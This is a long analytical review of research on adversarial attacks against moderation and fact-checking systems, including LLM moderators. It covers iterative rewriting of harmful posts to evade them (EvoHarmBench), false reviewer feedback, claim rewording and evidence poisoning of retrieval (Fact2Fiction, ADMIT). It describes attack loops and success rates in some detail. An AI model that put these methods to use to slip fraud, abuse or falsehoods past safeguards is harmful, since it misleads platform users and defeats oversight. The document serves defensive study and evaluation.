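The attack fooled the classifiers in 97 percent of attempts, even though one classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, had been adversarially trained. It often needed a very large number of queries, averaging about 15,500 per rumour thread against RoBERTa.

Human raters judged the altered texts much less favorably, finding that only 7 percent of those they examined kept their original meaning, while 63 percent had a different meaning and 30 percent were nonsense. One attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

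All the texts the raters judged came from the fact-checking task, and 96 percent were attacks on RoBERTa. On that task, BeamAttack fooled RoBERTa every time, with an average BODEGA score of 0.82. If the raters' sample was representative, counting only texts that kept their meaning would reduce the success rate from 100 percent to about 7 percent. BeamAttack did worst of all the entries the raters evaluated, so the gap should be smaller for other methods. But a high automatic score isn't enough to show that an attack preserves meaning.

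Much of the problem comes from how BeamAttack searches. The language model proposes words that fit the grammar, and these can include opposites of the original word. BeamAttack compares meanings only at the end, when all the remaining versions may already have lost the original meaning.

### Fake news that sounds like reputable reporting

Restyling attacks use a language model to rewrite a whole false story in the tone of a respected news outlet. Wei and colleagues say these attacks keep the deceptive meaning but change the style, sentiment or signs of credibility that many detectors rely on. BODEGA's classifier for hyperpartisan news is one such detector. It receives only the article, can't check facts, and was trained on labels based on the outlet's overall bias.

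A restyled version of the orange juice claim might be "Researchers have linked the consumption of orange juice to fatal outcomes." This drops the capital letters and exclamation mark but would still leave a reader with a false belief. It is also vaguer, since "linked" is weaker than "causes", and it attributes the claim to invented researchers. Even a person might be unsure whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

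Whether restyling counts as a successful attack depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to find false claims should still catch a calmer version of a false story. But one meant to find propaganda or hyperpartisan writing may be right to pass a truly neutral version, because the text may no longer belong in that category.

The matching defence, used by a detector called SheepDog, is to train the detector on several restyled versions of each article, all with the same label. This should make it depend less on tone, because tone is no longer a useful clue, but a detector that sees only the article still has no outside evidence about whether the story is true.

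### EvoHarmBench: twelve rounds against LLM moderators

BODEGA's classifiers are old and small compared with the language models that platforms now use. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer language models as moderators. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese-language posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. People had written these posts to evade moderation, and the posts did so until other users reported them. About a fifth of the posts belonged to each of five categories: adverts that lure users to other sites or contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

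Five professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar aims and disguises. Each attack produces one rewriting strategy for a whole cluster, because a disguise that works for many posts is more useful than one that works for a single post.

In each round of an attack, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model, rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a reason. DeepSeek also compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recognise the harmful message. It then uses all of these results to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it improves the cluster's overall score.

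A rewrite counts as a success if the moderator passes it and the rating is at least 3. This prevents an attack from succeeding by removing the harmful content. The table shows the percentage of posts that got past each of the seven leading models, first as originally written and then after 12 rounds. The last two columns give the results after 12 rounds for the categories with the lowest and second-highest averages.

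| Moderator | As written | After 12 rounds | Abuse | Gambling and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 92.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 | 95.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 90.5 |
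| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 | 89.8 |

Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Six versions of smaller models did even worse, averaging 91.2 percent. Jian and colleagues had trained three of them on 5,000 real examples from a moderation platform, but this made little difference.

### Testing the 80 percent

The 80 percent is not an estimate of how much rule-breaking content gets past these models in general, because the starting posts were far from typical. All of them had already escaped a platform's moderation, and the seven models missed 38 percent of them before any rewriting. But rewriting clearly had a large effect. At least 68 percent of the posts that the models originally caught got through after rewriting.

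The judgement of whether harmful intent survived is less reliable, because the language model that made it could compare each disguised post with the original, which someone scrolling past an advert could not do. A rating of 3 is also a fairly lenient threshold. A post with contact details can receive it even if readers need considerable reasoning to work them out, and many potential customers would presumably give up.

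People checked a sample of the rewrites that had got past the moderators. They recognised the harmful intent in 84 percent of those the automatic judge had accepted and 77 percent of those it had rejected, so its ratings only weakly predicted what people understood. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate is a lower bound, because the judge rejected so many rewrites that people could understand.

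That conclusion is too strong for the seven leading models. Counted successes make up 80.3 percent of all posts, and if 84 percent of them are genuine, they amount to 67 percent of all posts. Some of the remaining 19.7 percent were blocked, but even if none had been, adding 77 percent of them would bring the total only to 82 percent. If the human sample is representative, the true figure is therefore between 67 and 82 percent, and 80.3 percent is near the top of that range.

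The result also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Gemini 3.1 Pro let through 73.0 percent of posts when DeepSeek's model rewrote them, but only 39.9 percent when Qwen3-32B did, compared with 37.1 percent with no rewriting. With GPT-5.5, the figure was 12.3 percent, mostly because the model refused, gave warnings or wrote something acceptable instead. An attacker therefore needs a model that rewrites posts well and doesn't refuse, but DeepSeek's model is openly available.

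The attacker also gets an explanation of every decision and makes about 60,000 submissions per moderator (12 rounds of 5,002 posts) with no risk of a ban. Jian and colleagues measured success on the same posts they had used to improve each strategy, so the strategies might work less well on new posts.

An attacker could reduce the need for feedback from one moderator by reusing posts rewritten to get past another. When the researchers submitted finished rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini to one of the other two, 49 to 55 percent succeeded, roughly 14 to 21 percentage points more than the original posts did against the same moderators. So an attacker who reused rewrites in this way would lose around half of the benefit of rewriting.

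Attacks don't always transfer to other models, however. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) found that at most 15 percent of the altered texts that fooled BERT or RoBERTa also fooled Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model from Meta. Each text had individual words changed to fool one particular classifier, whereas EvoHarmBench's strategies have to work for whole clusters of posts.

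EvoHarmBench has no acceptable posts, so it can't measure wrongful removals. It instructed moderators to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient. Stricter instructions might catch many more rewrites but also remove many innocent posts, and the experiment can't measure that trade-off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. The strongest finding is the increase from 38 to 80 percent under the same instructions, because it shows that a single test with fixed posts can badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

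### False feedback from a reviewer

On some platforms, a language model judges a post, a human reviewer comments on that judgement, and the model decides again. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (August 2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues tested what happens if the reviewer's comment is false and the post itself is unchanged.

The researchers used two collections of English posts that people had labelled as hateful or normal. After judging a post, a model received a comment from a supposed reviewer who argued for the wrong answer. Some comments simply contradicted the model. Others gave a misleading reason, for example that an insult was a joke between friends, or proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful. The most elaborate did both.

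On the larger collection, the most damaging type of comment reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84 to 63 percent and Gemini-2.5's from 85 to 44 percent. The two models' ordinary accuracy did not predict this difference. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 76 to 22 percent. Even a plain contradiction with hardly any argument lowered Gemini-2.5's accuracy by 20 points, though it lowered GPT-5.1's by only 3.

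The attack caused errors on both hateful and normal posts. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 78 to 56 percent on hateful posts and from 90 to 71 percent on normal ones. Most of the models were easier to get to label a normal post hateful than to label a hateful post normal, but the opposite was true of Llama-3.1-8B. A dishonest reviewer could therefore use the method to get someone else's acceptable posts removed as well as to protect hateful ones.

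Asking the model to judge again without relying on the feedback helped only partly, bringing Qwen3-8B's accuracy back to 44 percent. Adding a correct reviewer comment before the false one brought it to 54 percent, but only because the model then called almost everything hateful. It correctly classified 99.8 percent of hateful posts and 7.6 percent of normal ones.

The attacker must be able to write in the reviewer's channel. A dishonest employee or contractor might have that access, as might someone who has taken over a reviewer's account, but an ordinary user normally wouldn't. If a platform passed users' appeals or reports to the model in a similar form, many more people could try the attack, although Lu and colleagues didn't test that. A model that ignored every comment would resist the attack completely, but honest reviewers could never correct its mistakes.

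### Differences between targeted groups

Average success rates could hide differences that depend on whom a post is about. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for such differences in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments. They used human-written Wikipedia comments and machine-written statements about minority groups.

The paper's white-box attack replaced individual words. On the Wikipedia comments, it changed 68 percent of BERT's decisions and 33 percent of RoBERTa's. On the machine-written statements, it changed 69 percent of BERT's and 61 percent of RoBERTa's. The paper also reports that accuracy under attack fell almost to zero, but this figure covers only altered texts that had already fooled the classifier.

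Most of the successful attacks on the Wikipedia comments also made acceptable comments look toxic, which doesn't help someone trying to evade moderation. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic before the attacks, so at least 88 percent of the successful attacks on BERT must have started with an acceptable comment. In one example, changing "USA" to "us" made the classifier label as toxic a complaint that the immigration system "in the USA" is full of absurdities.

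To compare groups, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the two internal components that contributed most to the errors and measured how many of the altered texts the classifier then judged correctly. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points overall, with gains of 50 points for comments about Black people, 58 for comments about white people and 90 for comments about Hindus. For the machine-written statements, accuracy rose by as little as 10 points for those about Chinese people and by more than 40 for those about Native Americans.

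The paper describes these gaps as unequal vulnerability to attack, but the figures measure how well a repair worked. Comparing vulnerability directly would require the share of attempted attacks that succeeded for each group. Some of the largest gains also rest on very few examples, with fewer than 30 for comments about Hindus, Buddhists or people with intellectual disabilities. The figures better support the concern that a repair can greatly improve a classifier's average accuracy under attack but help much less with posts about some groups than others.

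## Laboratory attacks that reword claims to mislead fact-checking systems

Rewording a post can mislead a classifier that reads the text. In a fact-checking system, it can also disrupt the search for evidence.

### One claim, three failures

To refute the false claim "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France," a system has to find a page that gives the height of the Millau Viaduct and then recognise that the viaduct is taller.

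An attacker could instead write, "The Iron Lady of Paris beats everything else in the country for height." Many people know this nickname for the Eiffel Tower, but a search for these words might return pages about Margaret Thatcher, who was also called the Iron Lady. If retrieval fails in this way, the system will probably answer "not enough information".

The reworded claim "France has no structure taller than the Eiffel Tower" keeps the main search terms, so the system should still find the right page. But a model that matches words and ignores "no" could give the wrong verdict by treating a page about a taller structure as support.

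A vaguer version, "A much-loved landmark in the capital rises above everything else in the country", can cause both failures. The search has no name to look for, and even if it finds the right page, the model must work out which landmark the claim refers to.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, measured the effects on evidence retrieval and verdicts separately. A language model rewrote claims from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related collection with longer claims, using 15 persuasion techniques common in propaganda. Repeating part of a claim made a verdict model accept 17 percent of the false claims it had previously caught, even though the researchers gave it the correct evidence. Repetition barely affected retrieval, lowering the share of relevant evidence in the top five results by 6 percentage points for a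 keyword search and 2 points for a search that compares meanings.

Replacing specific details with vague ones, such as "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season", impaired both the evidence search and the verdict. The share of evidence found fell by 54 and 44 percentage points in the two searches, and the verdict model accepted 27 percent of the false claims.

### The first contest and the discovery of shortcuts

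FEVER's claims are short sentences that annotators wrote from Wikipedia, and many follow the same few patterns. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) wrote 65 rules that reword claims with the most common patterns. One rule turns the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt." Six systems lost between 11 and 29 percentage points of accuracy on the altered claims. But 42 of the rules also added a negation that reversed the correct answer, so some of the errors occurred because the systems mishandled a simple "not".

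*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that used these rules as its baseline. Builders submitted fact-checking systems, breakers wrote claims to defeat them, and fixers tried to repair the weaknesses. Breakers could test 50 claims twice a day and see how all eight systems scored. As in FEVER, a correct verdict counted only if the system also provided the correct evidence.

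DOMLIN scored highest on ordinary claims, at 68 percent, but scored 36 percent on the breakers' claims. Papelo, which ranked seventh of eight on ordinary claims, was the most resilient, scoring 37 percent on the breakers' claims. Only one team entered the repair stage, and it raised its score on the breakers' claims from 33 to 37 percent.

The organisers also checked whether each attack was grammatical and correctly labelled, and they reduced a team's score for attacks that failed these checks. *DeSePtion* (2020), by the team CUNLP, reports that the team's claims caused a failure rate of 68.5 percent, which the correction cut to 55.8 percent. The correction mattered more for another team, NbAuzDrLqg. The published figures imply that its claims caused failures about 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than those of the eventual winner, TMLab. But 35 percent of its claims broke the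 rules, and it finished last of the three qualifying teams.

TMLab's entry included nine paraphrases that borrowed vocabulary from unrelated texts. On average, the systems gave the right verdict on 43 percent of them, but never with the right evidence. Nine claims are too few for a reliable rate, but systems that reached the right verdict without the right evidence were probably guessing.

Schuster and colleagues found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) that models trained on FEVER could often predict the verdict from a claim's phrasing without reading any evidence. For example, annotators often wrote false claims by adding a negation, so "did not" became a clue that a claim was false.

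Models can still classify many claims correctly without seeing evidence. On a FEVER test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, Leite and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model that saw only the claims was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when it also had the correct evidence. Guessing would give 50 percent, though some of the model's accuracy may come from facts it had already learned. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that the most accurate model on a collection of climate claims from social media, at 62 percent, saw no evidence. It beat two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest that retrieved evidence, partly because those systems often retrieved the wrong documents.

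Attackers can deliberately exploit these shortcuts with trigger words. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) describes a white-box attack in which Atanasova and colleagues (2020) searched for short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen verdict when added to a claim. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack worked particularly well at changing verdicts from "supported" to "refuted", which could help someone discredit a true claim but not pass off a false one.

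Rewriting claims in conversational language can also mislead fact-checking systems. In a 2021 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Liu and colleagues, a language model trained on dialogue rewrote FEVER claims in a chatty style. One retriever's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, fell from 90 to 72.2 percent, so it missed nearly three times as many. Most of the harm from this kind of rewording seems to occur during retrieval. When Leite and colleagues supplied the correct evidence, an informal style lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER only from 94 to 90 percent.

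People write informally on social media without trying to evade fact-checking, so retrieval may be poor even without an attack. The best method that Usmanova and colleagues tested found 12 percent of the relevant documents in its top five results for the climate posts, compared with 73 percent for scientific claims written by experts. Informal wording explains only part of this gap, because the climate collection also had about 76 times as many documents to search.

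### FactEval: small edits against language models

By 2025, researchers were using general language models to judge claims, and Mamta and Cocarascu tested whether these were less sensitive to small edits. Their paper reports 16 kinds of change, though its list of examples has 17. Some are everyday variations, such as contractions, typos and numbers written as words. Others are odder, such as adding "and true is true" three times or replacing letters with digits that look similar. The program chose words at random instead of looking for those that mattered most to the model. It left the evidence unchanged, so the test covers only the verdict stage.

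The table gives the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. BERT was trained on FEVER, Mistral 7B was given six solved examples, and Gemma 7B was given none.

| Change to the claim | BERT | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 13.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 13.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Typos | 20.2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| "And true is true" added three times | 14.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
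| Shuffled word order | 22.2 | 28.6 | 16.0 |
| Look-alike digits and symbols, heavier version | 48.2 | 48.7 | 34.3 |

BERT was the most accurate model on the original claims, at 94 percent, but minor edits hurt it much more than the others. Contractions, expansions, spelled-out numbers, synonyms and grammatical slips each lowered its accuracy by 13.0 to 13.5 percent, although they affect different words in different claims. Because these losses are so similar, some of the drop may have a common cause other than the edits, perhaps how the researchers prepared the altered test sets.

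For Mistral and Gemma, edits that a reader would barely notice had little effect, and the most damaging edits also made the text harder to read. Shuffling the words can destroy a claim's meaning altogether. The results are therefore weak evidence that random edits could get a readable false claim past these models. More careful rewording might still work, but nobody had yet tested it thoroughly against systems that search the web.

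### DECEIVE-AFC: rewording against systems that search

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, built an automated attack that rewords claims to mislead fact-checking systems. It changes only the claim, because planting false documents would require some control over web search results. The black-box attack develops each claim against a stand-in for the target, a different fact-checker that the attacker can query freely.

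To attack the Eiffel Tower claim, a language model called the generator would first rewrite the sentence using one of ten methods. Four of these make searching harder, for example by using an unusual name for the tower or adding background details. Four make reasoning harder, with double negatives or nested clauses. The other two turn a simple claim into one that must be checked in steps, so a system might have to identify "the structure that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair" before checking the height.

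Next, the stand-in, a version of GPT-4o with web search, checks the new sentence and explains its verdict. An evaluator compares the verdict and explanation with those for the original claim. A separate meaning guard tests whether the rewording has changed the claim's meaning. A planner uses both results to decide whether to stop, refine the sentence, try a related method or switch to a different approach. The loop runs for up to ten rounds, with smaller gains in the later ones.

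Ou and colleagues ran the attack on 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true. It reduced the stand-in's accuracy from 90.5 to 57.4 percent. They then gave the reworded claims to three other systems, all of which use language models and search the web. HiSS divides a claim into smaller ones and checks each, LEMMA writes several search queries, and DEFAME chooses which tools to use and how deeply to search. The table compares the attack with spelling changes taken from FactEval.

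| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy after DECEIVE-AFC | DECEIVE-AFC success rate | Success rates of spelling changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 4.3–8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 6.7–12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 5.8–8.9% |

(The range for HiSS leaves out look-alike digits, because HiSS refused to judge many of the claims that contained them.)

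DEFAME was the most accurate system on the original claims and lost the most accuracy when they were reworded. Half the claims were true and half were false, so an accuracy of 53.7 percent is little better than guessing.

The comparison with spelling changes favours DECEIVE-AFC, which had up to ten attempts per claim with feedback on each, while the spelling changes were random and had no feedback. The gap therefore reflects extra effort as well as a better method. In theory, the risk of a ban discourages repeated attempts, but an attacker using this method would avoid most of that risk, because all the failed attempts go to the stand-in and a platform would see only the finished claim.

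The stand-in's performance may have dropped partly because rewording a claim can make published fact-checks of it harder to find. Ou and colleagues note that the stand-in often found fact-checking articles containing the original claim and its verdict. This is a realistic danger for platforms that try to recognise claims fact-checkers have already debunked. It matters less for new rumours, which have no such articles yet.

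### True claims judged false

Like BODEGA's main results, these accuracy figures combine false claims that pass as true with true claims judged false. Leite and colleagues reported the two errors separately and found that the second was far more common. When RoBERTa had the correct evidence for FEVER claims, a randomly chosen persuasion technique made it accept 7 percent of the false claims it had caught and reject 39 percent of the true claims it had accepted. Emotional or slogan-like language apparently makes a claim look less like its evidence, and the model then tends to judge it false.

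DECEIVE-AFC may have had a similar effect. The paper doesn't break down its results by true and false claims, but its other figures allow an estimate. If "positive" claims are the true ones, as the word suggests, the stand-in's accuracy fell from 85 to 40 percent on true claims and from about 96 to 75 percent on false ones. In that case, after rewording, it missed roughly a fifth of the false claims it had originally caught. If "positive" means false, the two results are reversed and the attack was much more useful for spreading falsehoods.

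Attackers succeed far more often when they can choose among several rewrites. When the attacker could see RoBERTa's scores and pick the most damaging of the 15 versions, the share of false claims that passed rose from 7 to 76 percent. This is close to the rate of about 74 percent expected if each technique had worked independently at its own measured rate, which ranged from 1 to 38 percent.

### When a reworded claim is still the same claim

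To test how much preserving meaning affects their results, Ou and colleagues switched off the meaning guard while the attack developed its claims, but still checked meaning at the end. The results come from the stand-in.

| Version of the attack | Verdicts flipped | Flipped with meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| With the meaning guard | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Without the meaning guard | 43.3% | 23.1% |

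The unguarded attack flipped verdicts slightly more often, but only 53 percent of its flips were valid, compared with 87 percent for the guarded attack. The guard filtered out bad results and also steered later rounds towards rewordings that could produce valid flips.

The final checks were more lenient than those inside the loop. During the loop, one program had to rate the two claims as very similar, and another had to find that each implied the other. For the final count, a lower similarity rating was enough, and the claims only had to avoid contradicting each other. "The Eiffel Tower is one of the tallest structures in France" is true, but it could pass that test because it doesn't contradict the original claim. People therefore reviewed the claims that met only the lenient standard and judged whether they kept the original factual intent.

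The human review makes the lenient standard defensible, but the paper doesn't report how many successes depended on that standard or how often the reviewers agreed. Some of the attack's methods also leave room for disagreement. One adds conditional or speculative wording, which Ou and colleagues say doesn't change whether the claim is true. But "If the guidebooks are right, the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France" is a weaker claim than the original, and a cautious fact-checker could reasonably treat it differently.

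*AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) applies a much stricter rule that a rewrite of a false claim must preserve the same false statement. In one example, the original claim gave 2010 as the release year of the film *Reign Over Me*, which came out in 2007. The language model Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. Its rewrite was fluent and on the same subject, but it replaced the falsehood with the truth. Annotators examined 420 rewrites of FEVER claims and judged 217 (52 percent) invalid.

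AtomEval automates this check by breaking each claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any qualifying detail. It rejects a rewrite if one of these has changed while the other three match, and it also penalises lost facts, contradictions and unrelated additions. When Mistral-7B rewrote the claims, one obfuscation strategy succeeded 52 percent of the time against a fact-checking model given the evidence, but 24 percent after the validity check. GPT-4's rewrites stayed closer to the original claims and succeeded 7 percent of the time before the check and 6 percent after it. GPT-4's success rate did not exceed 8.2 percent with any of the five strategies, even before the check.

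Faithful rewording therefore seems to be much less effective when the system already has the right evidence and the attacker gets no feedback. DECEIVE-AFC had feedback and could also disrupt retrieval, which may explain its higher success rate. The corrected figures from AtomEval are estimates, since its automatic check makes mistakes. For example, it found 61 percent of the contradictions that annotators had marked, and about a third of the contradictions it flagged were false alarms.

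Leite and colleagues require only that a false claim stay false and a true claim stay true, because a stricter rule would exclude the changes in emphasis and framing that persuasion relies on. Their rule allows slogans that a similarity program would reject, but it also allows a change of subject. "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in Europe" is as false as the original, but refuting it takes different evidence.

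The researchers tested their rule by having people check a sample of 690 rewrites against the evidence, then dropped any technique that kept the original label 80 percent of the time or less. Among the remaining 15 techniques, fewer than 1.5 percent of rewrites had turned a true claim false or a false claim true. Many others could still have become too vague to judge either way. An attacker who picks the most damaging of 15 versions would tend to pick these vague rewrites, so the successful attacks behind the 76 percent rate probably include a higher share of invalid rewrites than the sample does.

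The best rule depends on what a study is trying to measure. AtomEval's rule suits a test of whether a model recognises the same statement in different words. Someone spreading misinformation may not care whether the wording is equivalent, as long as readers form the same false belief. By that standard, "The Iron Lady of Paris beats everything else in the country for height" works on anyone who knows the nickname, while "a much-loved landmark in the capital" may leave readers unsure which landmark is meant. None of these three studies asked readers what they believed after seeing the reworded claims.

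## Laboratory attacks that plant false evidence

A fact-checking system that retrieves evidence can be misled by errors in its sources. If the only page it finds gives the wrong height for the Millau Viaduct, it can reach the wrong verdict on a claim comparing the viaduct with the Eiffel Tower, even if its reasoning is perfect. Evidence poisoning exploits this weakness by planting false evidence while leaving the claim unchanged, whereas DECEIVE-AFC rewords the claim.

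For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the planted text, sometimes from among millions of others. The text must then sway the verdict, often against genuine evidence that the system found in the same search.

### What a similarity search measures

Many systems search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

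cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. If each text had only two numbers, a claim at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. The system compares the claim with every passage in its store and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, where k is often five or ten.

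The formula does not measure truth. "The Millau Viaduct is 50 metres shorter than the Eiffel Tower" is false, but it may score higher for the Eiffel Tower claim than an accurate engineering page that never mentions the tower. Attackers can also raise the score by copying words from the claim. PoisonedRAG, an attack that later studies use for comparison, puts the whole claim at the start of each planted passage, which helps with the first hurdle but does little for the second.

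### Generated articles in the evidence store

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used Grover, a language model built to write news-style articles. For each FEVER claim they tested, Grover wrote ten articles with the claim as the title. The researchers added the resulting paragraphs, nearly a million, to a store of 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. They used only claims whose correct verdict was "refuted" or "not enough information", so a successful attack would usually make a system return "supported".

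| System | Accuracy with original evidence | With at most one planted sentence retrieved | With no such limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% |
| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% |

A single planted sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy. The attack worked much better when the evidence store held no genuine evidence against the claim. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 74 to 40 percent on refuted claims, but from 72 to 18 percent on claims with not enough information.

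Du and colleagues then replaced Grover's articles with 74 million real news documents that shared keywords with the claims, and accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Few journalists have reason to write about FEVER's claims, and fewer still to misreport them, so the comparison is weak evidence about contentious topics. It does suggest that the amount of loosely related text matters much less than whether someone wrote the text for a particular claim.

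The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. Grover was given the exact wording of each claim, and for about 20 percent of claims it copied that wording. The researchers also assumed that a generated article would have a title that led the system to it, which removed much of the difficulty of getting the article retrieved.

### Hiding evidence and fabricating it

An attacker can also tamper with genuine evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) divides attacks on evidence into camouflaging, which hides the relevant facts, and planting, which introduces false ones. Camouflaging can leave evidence that is true but no longer useful. For example, an attacker could shorten "The Millau Viaduct, a bridge in southern France, is taller than the Eiffel Tower" to "The Millau Viaduct is a bridge in southern France," which can't be used to check a claim about the viaduct's height.

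Paraphrases that left out the important facts cut KGAT's accuracy on true claims from 89 to 51 percent. Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". Accuracy fell only when the paraphrase replaced the original sentence, and stayed at 89 percent when the researchers added the paraphrase but kept the original.

Planted evidence worked almost as well when the genuine evidence stayed in place. Sentences rewritten to agree with a false claim lowered accuracy on false claims from 71 to 49 percent when they replaced the originals, and to 51 percent when they appeared beside them. A version that generated several candidates and chose the most supportive lowered accuracy to 38 percent, with the genuine evidence still in place. Adding evidence is a more realistic threat than replacing it, because an outsider can easily publish a new page but can't edit a government website.

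Discrediting true claims was harder. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims by hand and generated evidence for them, with limited success. In many cases KGAT still labelled a claim as supported even though most of the sentences it had retrieved contradicted it. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that such models look for any agreement with the claim and ignore disagreement, which would also explain why one planted sentence can make a model accept a false claim. Rewording had the opposite bias in experiments by Leite and colleagues, causing models to judge true claims false more often than false claims true. Planting evidence therefore looks like the better way to get a false claim accepted, at least against models of this generation.

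### Systems that split claims and explain their verdicts

Newer systems break a claim into smaller questions and search for an answer to each. To check the Eiffel Tower caption, a system might search for "How tall is the Millau Viaduct?" A planted page that only praises the tower's height would probably not appear in the results.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on such systems. The attack first submits the claim and reads the verdict and published justification. A language model then splits the claim into up to ten questions, on the assumption that the fact-checker will ask similar ones. For each question, it plans a false answer that contradicts the justification and is consistent with the other false answers. It assigns more planted passages to the questions the justification relies on most, and a second program writes the passages.

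If the system's justification says that the viaduct's masts make it taller than the tower, a generic attack would repeat that the tower is taller. Fact2Fiction might instead plant a passage saying that official height rankings exclude masts, which would make the system's facts seem irrelevant without disputing them.

The researchers used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims examined by professional fact-checkers, each with its own store of about 820 web documents. They attacked only claims that a system had originally judged correctly. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa. The table gives success rates for two quantities of planted text, each expressed as a percentage of the genuine documents in the store.

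| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |
| Simple system that doesn't split claims | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |

Splitting claims gave some protection against PoisonedRAG but almost none against an attack that anticipated it.

A rate of 1 percent means about eight short planted passages, all written for one claim and competing with documents already gathered for that claim. At this rate, planted text made up 65 percent of what DEFAME retrieved. The researchers also put the passages straight into the store, whereas an attacker on the open web would first have to get them into the search results.

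The justifications helped the attack mainly by showing which questions to target. When He and colleagues spread the passages evenly over the questions, success at the 1 percent rate fell from 42.4 to 34.6 percent against DEFAME and from 46.0 to 33.6 percent against InFact. When they kept the targeting but wrote the false answers without the justification, success fell by less than 3 points. A platform that stopped publishing its reasoning would therefore weaken the attack but not prevent it, and its users would lose their main way of checking a verdict.

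### Planted text beside credible evidence

An attack that plants most of the passages a system retrieves may succeed simply by outnumbering the genuine evidence. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder case, in which the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker plants at most five.

One attack starts with a web search for the evidence a fact-checker is likely to find. A language model then writes a passage to overcome that evidence. The attacker tests the passage on their own fact-checker and revises it until the verdict changes. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, flat denials failed. The successful passage conceded that Amsterdam is the capital under the constitution but presented The Hague as the capital in practice.

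With five planted passages per claim, the attack reversed 75 percent of verdicts on average across 11 language models and four collections of claims. A single planted passage per claim, in a store of 5.4 million, reversed 58 percent of Llama 3.3's verdicts on FEVER claims. PoisonedRAG's passages reached the top ten just as reliably but succeeded about 14 percentage points less often, so they were less effective at changing the verdict once retrieved.

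Judging each passage separately and taking a vote, which was meant as a defence, raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o by 21 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a genuine passage often settles a claim only in combination with others and yields "not enough information" on its own, whereas every planted passage is written to be decisive.

The attack also succeeded less often on claims that GPT-4o could classify correctly without the false evidence. It succeeded on 52 percent of claims that the model could classify correctly both from its training alone and from genuine evidence, compared with 98 percent of those it could not classify correctly either way.

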